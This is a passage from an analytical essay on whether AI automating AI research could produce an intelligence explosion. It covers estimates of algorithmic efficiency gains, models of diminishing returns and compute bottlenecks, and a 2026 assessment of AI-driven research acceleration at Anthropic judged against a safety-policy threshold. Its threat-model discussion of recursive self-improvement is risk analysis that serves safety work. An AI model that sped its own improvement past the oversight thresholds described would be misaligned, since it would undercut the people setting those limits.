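| Correct balance of model size and text | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. In runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law brings in ten years.

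Measured efficiency can therefore rise even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The figure of 352 is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 scale is more than 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when extended that far. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as transformers. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the trends by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain.

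### When the bottleneck moves

Reasoning models show how progress on one part can make another worth improving. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that such training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Once pre-training had produced much stronger models, teaching them to use what they had learned could bring large gains. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute, though each answer cost more to produce.

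AI agents may not be able to follow every such move. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new architectures, where results are expensive to check. The largest gain in the table above came from this kind of work.

### Why estimates of past progress differ

Byrnes believes that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or at most about 30% a year. Ho's best guess for all improvements in AI software is 10 times *every year*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), to which Ho contributed, is about 6 times a year, assuming that an improvement is worth the same at every scale.

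| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, with the two exceptions above | 1.3 times |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text, at one small scale | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms from 2012 to 2023, as scale grew | 2.1 times |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | Pre-training, as scale grew | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 times |
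| Ho's best guess | All training, including data and post-training | 10 times |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Byrnes puts data, long-text methods and post-training into separate categories and does not add them up, while Ho's figure includes improvements of every kind. Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could explain efficiency growing 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at that rate the second would be about a million times as efficient, although the two models look fairly similar. He suspects that better data and growing scale account for most of the difference.

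Byrnes and Ho disagree more about Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year. The estimate is based on how well models predict text. Byrnes says better training data improves text prediction only slightly, so he attributes most of the measured progress to scale. For example, if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale between 2018 and 2025, Epoch's method would show efficiency growing 39% a year even if algorithms had not changed. Ho accepts that scale explains part of the progress. But he points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

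Byrnes is also sceptical of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was growing about 4-fold a year in 2025. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips now spend longer exchanging data. If engineers get back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as fast. But the company uses its chips no better than it did before the purchase, so counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain would count some of the progress twice. Engineers can keep finding gains of this kind as long as hardware keeps changing, but the gains on any one set of chips are limited.

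As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Karpathy's low-cost training program. GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat can match it for $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, hardware-specific optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible.

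Byrnes tentatively concludes from this history that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless someone finds a new paradigm. On that view, much of the later progress depends on new data and hardware.

### What fixed hardware would take away

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth and published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how more hardware can create new room for improvement. In the past, each increase in hardware let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before and easy discoveries remained. If AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and returns could diminish faster than the historical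 record suggests.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden quantify this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the estimate of *r* for computer vision and adjust it step by step.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pre-training | 4 |
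| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Steeper returns by 2030, as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The step from 3 to 1.7 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months while hardware grew. OpenAI measured the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy and found that it halved every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives about 1.7.

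This is a rough substitute for a fixed amount of hardware. The computing power needed for that level of accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so OpenAI was measuring progress with less and less computing power. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains might be slightly faster if hardware were truly fixed. The adjustment relies entirely on this one comparison, and their final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6.

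The language-model results could justify a larger cut to *r*. A 20-fold gain in small runs is only 37% of a 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Using 37% instead of 9/16 would reduce *r* from 3 to 1.1, and scaling the last adjustment proportionally would bring it to about 0.8, below the critical value of 1.

That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the laboratories in Davidson's scenario would have enormous numbers of chips. At the 2023 scale, the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and text would together have brought a gain of about 1,300 times as soon as someone invented them. A laboratory with fixed but plentiful chips could still gain that much from a new invention. It would lose the further gains that old inventions bring as computing power grows, which require no more research. Epoch AI notes that existing models of an explosion leave out this effect,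 so they may attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. But if Ho is right that software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, the estimates of *r* should roughly double. He still considers an explosion less likely than he did before he examined the evidence.

### What remains when the chips are fixed

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still increase the scale of its training, up to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. A laboratory in that position could make a one-time increase of up to ten times in the size of its largest run without buying more chips, but it would have to stop its experiments during that run.

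Small experiments would become more important, but they can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing a method on models of several sizes helps by showing whether its advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with under 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest. But OpenAI's mistaken formula of 2020 also came from extrapolating small runs. A laboratory that could not afford a large test might not discover such an error.

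With a fixed supply of chips, researchers could still find new ideas, but they might look for different ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past inventions may have favoured large scale because everyone expected computing power to grow. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they already have. They could also turn to post-training, prompts and harnesses, which take little computing power to test.

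Data may be the largest remaining source of improvement. Patel and Han found their 12-fold gain at a fixed amount of computing power. Much of the work was testing which filters produced better models, which AI agents could take over. But most of the collections they tested came from the same archive of web pages, and better selection eventually reaches a limit. Further gains would have to come from new material, such as text written by AI models or practice tasks for them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

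One common way to use AI-written data is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which performs nearly as well with about a fiftieth of the training compute. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original. Distillation of this kind reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still run many more copies of the smaller model and use them for research.

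## When AI that improves AI outruns diminishing returns

If AI systems do a laboratory's research, a method that halves the computing power each one needs lets the laboratory run twice as many on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. The additional AI researchers could look for further software improvements, and progress would speed up if their number grew faster than the difficulty of finding those improvements.

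### The condition r > 1

Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought paper, imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, while the number of researchers doubles.

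The Jones law leads to the same condition. With fixed chips, research input *I* is proportional to efficiency *A*, so *I* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Substituting this into the law gives

(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) = θ*c*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. At *r* = 1 the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 100 days.

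| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 200 days | 476 days | 2,461 days |
| 1 | 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 57 days | 29 days | 579 days |

At *r* = 1.25, an endless series of doublings would take about 773 days in total, or 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. Something would stop real progress before then, so the result mainly shows that the formula cannot hold forever.

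Ideas keep getting harder to find even at *r* = 1.25. The tenth doubling takes 147 times as much research as the first, but by then there are 512 times as many AI researchers, so it takes only 29% as long. The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in chips, crops and medicine therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion. Unlike better crops, better AI software would provide more researchers to work on the next improvement.

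*r* determines whether progress speeds up, and λ affects how sharply it does. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 1.25, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the endless series of doublings would take 15 times as long as the first.

The condition also depends on how much a gain in *A* enlarges the workforce. *A* measures the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the power needed to run it. Davidson and Houlden, in their own Forethought paper, estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency lets the same computing power run two to four times as many copies. At the low end of that range, the workforce grows only with the square root of *A*, and *r* would have to exceed 2. A laboratory could instead use the training gain to build a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden treat that as equivalent to extra copies, so they doubled the computer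 vision estimate of *r* before adjusting it for other factors.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else held research back. They acknowledge that the data are limited. Most of the earlier estimates for software also have ranges that extend below 1.

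Progress can be fast even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think the capacity of leading AI systems now grows by roughly that much each year from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

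### The time each round takes

An endless series of doublings in a finite time would also require AI systems to build their successors faster and faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability cannot become infinite by any date if the time for one round of improvement, which it calls the *generation time*, has a minimum above zero, however small. Only a finite number of rounds would fit before that date.

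Growth could still be faster than any exponential. For example, if each generation adds the square of its predecessor's capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. But the essay considers it quite plausible that growth will instead accelerate as AI takes over from human researchers and each round gets shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would continue at a steady, much higher rate and finally level off near a ceiling.

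Training time limits how short a round can be. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can now take three months or more. A laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the results barely changed. But they assumed that training time could keep halving whenever the pace of progress doubled, so they did not test the effect of a fixed minimum training time.

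In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates the effect of such a delay. The paper divides how much a small gain in AI capability boosts later research by how much harder it makes the next gain to find. The result is a reproduction number, much like Yudkowsky's *k*. If this number is 2 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of a small gain can double at most once every six months, however much the laboratory spends on research.

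The number can exceed 1 for an industry even if it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each gain leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at the company that made it and 0.4 times as large at the other, through published papers or shared tools. The combined number is 1.1, so progress across the two reinforces itself, though neither could sustain it alone.

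### A ceiling on software

Better software can raise the performance of a fixed set of chips only up to a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduce *r* by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that it reaches 0 at the ceiling. Progress speeds up until *r* falls to 1 and then slows down. Counted in doublings, this turning point comes a sixth of the way to the ceiling if *r* starts at 1.2, and 72% of the way if it starts at 3.6.

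The next table applies this rule to two ceilings, one about a million times the starting point and the other about a trillion times. In both cases *r* starts at 2, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| | Ceiling 20 doublings away | Ceiling 40 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| First five doublings together | 287 days | 284 days |
| Gain when progress is fastest | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |
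| Length of the fastest doubling | 10 days | 1.2 days |

The two cases look almost the same for the first nine months, because a single doubling uses up only a small part of the distance to the ceiling in either case, so *r* barely changes. But the second case keeps accelerating for twice as many doublings, so it ends up far larger and faster. The ceiling affects the start only if it is so close that *r* has already fallen to about 1 by the time AI takes over the research.

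Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin when AI has taken over all AI research at a company, and they hold the number of chips constant. They draw their starting values from the ranges in the table. An order of magnitude is a factor of 10.

| Starting value | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
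| Orders of magnitude to the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |

To estimate the immediate speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but their formula gives a speed-up of only about 15 times because researchers get in each other's way and share the same chips. Surveys of AI researchers suggested 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate to be cautious.

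They estimate how much more efficient AI can become before reaching its limit by comparing it with people. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸. Allowing for uncertainty, AI would have to become 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient to learn as efficiently as a person. They add another 4 to 10 because human learning is far from ideal. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives studying the subject they work in.

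The simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that gain to software, so three years of progress would require six years' worth of software improvement. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

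The acceleration is also fairly gradual. At an *r* of 2.5, with the middle value for crowding, software has to double between five and six times before the pace of progress doubles. Much of the expected speed-up therefore comes from the initial jump in labour, not from the feedback that follows.

Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their exact probabilities. They call the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty and note that *r* might fall much sooner than they assume, or hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. They also start with a sudden jump, although weaker AI systems would probably have found many of the easy improvements first. In a version where AI takes over gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30%, but that version also assumes a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling.

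Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion without estimating how far away the limit is. If progress becomes ever harder near a limit while the boost from better AI stays bounded, the reproduction number must fall below 1 before AI reaches the limit. Any explosion within one approach to AI would therefore end in a slowdown, though a new approach could start another explosion.

### Uneven reach

These calculations treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of weaker ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would imply enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

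The apple-picking model makes the opposite assumption. In the version that Cunningham and Shetty use for self-improvement, each generation finds every improvement within its reach, so extra copies add nothing. The number of improvements found so far determines how far the next generation can reach. Progress keeps itself going without human help only if the density of improvements at the current reach, multiplied by the reach gained from each improvement, exceeds 1.

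Suppose there are 50 apples in each metre of the tree's height, and each apple picked makes the next robot 3 centimetres taller. The product is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, so each gain in height is 1.5 times the last. A robot that is 10 centimetres taller than its predecessor finds five new apples, so the next one is 15 centimetres taller still, and the one after that gains 22.5 centimetres. Higher up, where there are only 20 apples per metre, the product is 0.6. A gain of 10 centimetres then leads to gains of 6 and 3.6 centimetres, and all the gains after the first 10 centimetres add up to only 15 centimetres.

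An explosion could therefore stop halfway up the tree with plenty of apples left above. It could start again if people picked enough of the higher apples to make the next robot taller. An *r* estimated from human research would not reveal a sparse stretch, because humans in this model can reach the whole tree. Nobody has measured how densely improvements are spaced in AI research. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR's agents stopped after a gain of about 1.5%, but people later found much larger gains, so sparse stretches are plausible.

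Tadepalli combines the two views by dividing AI research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and only humans can do the rest. Better AI can do a larger share of the tasks, or do more work on the tasks it already does with the same chips.

AI needs both to do more research tasks and to become cheaper to run. Given Tadepalli's estimate of how well work on one task can substitute for work on another, even unlimited AI labour would increase research output at most about sixfold if AI can do only half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. If AI learns to do every task but stays as expensive to run as before, and the chips provide as much labour as the human staff, total research output can at most double.

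An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability, and the lower return determines its pace. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%.

The capability figure is less certain than its size suggests. It relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which come mostly from software and research tasks with known human completion times. AI may advance more slowly on parts of research where success is hard to check, in which case capability could be the limiting factor after all.

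### Growth spurts

An acceleration may be only temporary, even when most of the possible improvement is still to come. Cunningham and colleagues give two causes, one of which is a low limit on how much AI can improve the part it is working on, such as a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed.

The other cause is a part of the system that AI does not improve. Take the earlier training run, in which one part takes 80 hours and the other takes 20, and suppose AI improves only the 80-hour part. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5 for that part, so that *r* would be 2 if it were the whole run. If the size of the AI workforce depends on the efficiency of the whole run, and *s* is the improved part's share of the running time, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration becomes

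0.5 + *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1

The 0.5 is 1 − β, the effect of the part's past progress on the absolute size of its next gains. The *s* measures how much a gain in this part enlarges the workforce. The last term, 1 − *s*, measures how quickly those gains lose their effect on the whole run as the part's share shrinks.

The condition holds only while *s* is above 75%. It starts at 80% and falls to 75% when the improved part takes 60 hours and the whole run takes 80. The acceleration therefore ends once the run is 1.25 times as fast as it was at the start, even though *r* is 2 for the part that AI is improving. If the improved part had started at 99 hours and the rest at 1 hour, the acceleration would have lasted until the run took 4 hours, a 25-fold speed-up.

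An explosion may also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skills feed back into AI research. If the broad skills depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply, AI could keep getting better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much more useful for other work.

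### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. If the number of chips is fixed, each researcher has less computing power as the workforce grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine how much this matters.

The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily researchers can replace computing power. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. Careful thinking can largely make up for missing experiments if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, research eventually stalls without more experiments.

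The table shows what happens when a laboratory has 100 times as much research labour but no more computing power, assuming the two inputs have equal weight in the formula for research effort.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | β below 0 |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited | *r* above 2 |
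| 2 | 30 times | unlimited | *r* above 1 |

The condition in the first row is very demanding. A β below 0 means ideas get easier to find as research advances, in which case human researchers alone could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. Davidson and Houlden assume the middle row. They reduced their *r* to allow for fixed computing power, so their threshold is 1, not 2. If σ is below 1, their model is too optimistic.

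Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the analysis gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion if *r* is above 1. The other gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

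The two versions conflict because they measure computing power differently. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at the largest scale becomes ten times more expensive. The companies bought far more computing power per employee as its price fell, which suggests that it can replace labour. But they did not switch from large experiments to researchers as those experiments became more expensive, which suggests that research needs both.

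Both estimates have serious problems. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. The other estimate relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments stayed constant, so the finding that companies did not cut back on them partly follows from that assumption. The study also has only 27 observations, too few to settle the dispute.

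Better algorithms might also ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, because both inputs have doubled. The condition for acceleration is then again *r* > 1.

This works only if experiments do not have to grow with the most advanced models. If a laboratory spends every efficiency gain on a more capable model and has to test its ideas at that model's full scale, it can run no more experiments than before. Smaller tests help. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion. If σ is below 1 and experiments must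 keep pace with the largest models, an explosion would require AI systems to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because nobody knows how far such predictions can improve. Many promising ideas fail at larger scale, so the shortage of computing power is a stronger objection to an explosion than diminishing returns alone. This objection is weaker for prompts and harnesses, which take little computing power to test.

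### What an explosion and a fizzle require

The models differ mainly in what they assume limits research.

| Model | Explosion requires | Fizzle follows if |
|---|---|---|
| Jones law with AI researchers | *r* stays above 1 | each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last |
| Davidson and Houlden | *r* starts above 1 and the ceiling is distant | *r* starts below 1 or soon falls below it |
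| Cunningham and Shetty | many improvements lie just beyond the current reach | AI reaches a sparse stretch and people do not help it past |
| Tadepalli | AI gets cheaper to run and takes over human tasks, both fast enough | either kind of progress is too slow |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI can improve each part that becomes a bottleneck | the improved part nears its ceiling or stops mattering |
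| Whitfill and Wu | researchers can replace experiments, or experiments get cheaper as AI improves | research needs full-scale experiments that the chips cannot provide |

A single laboratory could face several of these limits at once, so an *r* above 1 does not guarantee an explosion. Timing also matters, because a bottleneck that appears after the first doubling prevents an explosion, while one after a millionfold gain only ends one already under way.

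## How strong the feedback is in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. They found the feedback a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Two months later, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both can be right, because AI can speed up progress a great deal without sustaining the acceleration by itself.

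### The calibration

The estimate multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first number is the return to research, *r*. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled, which makes *r* equal to 1. This is the quick method that greatly overestimated *r* for the chess program Stockfish. It would also overestimate *r* here if AI research is still slowing down after a fast start.

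The second number is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The third is how many points better algorithms add. Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in computing power. On a natural logarithmic scale this comes to 6.5 points per unit, so the condition is

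*r* × (rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

If *r* is 1, research productivity must rise by at least 1/6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%, per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

At 15% per point, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points and so roughly doubles research effort. When *r* is 1, that is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last.

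To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point, which makes the product 0.56. Doubling efficiency would therefore raise research effort by only about half, so the next doubling would take longer. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points for the product to reach the threshold.

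### What the answer depends on

A 10% change in any of the three numbers changes the product by 10%, so the most uncertain number affects the result most. That number is the rise in research effort per point, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains on engineering tasks also overstate gains in research, which needs experiments as well as labour.

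The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | *r* | Rise in research effort per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 1 | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| AI doubled productivity | 1 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| AI raised productivity 1.4-fold | 1 | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 8.7% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 8.7% | 1.18 |

Only the last row passes the threshold. It uses Ho's best guess for all improvements in AI software, including data and post-training. If software improves that fast, the fourfold productivity gain would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But the row still assumes that research effort triples each year. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown more than threefold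 a year, *r* is lower than 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the rise in research effort per point from spending instead of surveys. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the rise equals the share of the budget spent on running AI multiplied by γ, the proportional increase in copies of the old model that would be worth as much as a model that scores one point higher. Research from 2023 implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, or 15 to 30% more copies. Even if γ is 0.3, the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI would not be enough.

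Both routes average over a period when AI was changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues believe the rise per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

The calibration also leaves out other kinds of feedback. Better AI can find more efficient ways to run AI, which gives the company more AI labour from the same chips. It can also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Either effect would add to the total feedback and could push it over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the first effect is currently weak, because METR's agents stopped making progress on the NanoGPT speedrun after a few thousand dollars of spending.

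### Naam's lower estimate

Naam thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the central figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a shortfall of less than twofold. His chart of the feedback's strength cites their model, which produces his range if a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. The productivity gains in METR's survey give a similar answer, with the feedback about 4 to 7 times too weak. A large part of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers, not from different theories of how the feedback works.

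Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, but this depends on the scale used to measure progress. Each 15-point gain on the Epoch index takes ten times as much computing power, which looks like sharply diminishing returns if every point counts as an equal amount of progress. But a point has no natural size. If each one stands for the same percentage increase in something useful, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the same data show usefulness growing as a power of computing power. Plotting the index against computing power cannot show which description is right.

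The objection does not apply to the estimate of 5 to 10, as long as both parts of the calculation use the same scale. If Epoch made each point half as large, Opus 4.8 would be 32 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, and each point would raise research effort by half as much. But a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, so the product would still be 0.56.

Naam's third argument is that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. Naam wrote this in September 2026, before METR published evidence from inside Anthropic.

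### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

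METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

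*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

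Outsiders cannot check that attribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, where success is easy to measure. Progress on other work may have been slower.

Under the apple-picking model, a stronger AI agent brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models fit this fairly well, with a jump at Mythos and otherwise little change in the rate. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The company's unreleased models do not fit, because they continue the faster trend. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Several jumps in quick succession could still look like steady acceleration.

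The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly put the effect of AI on its research at less than a doubling. An unpublished version of its report called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

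### How much faster the researchers must be

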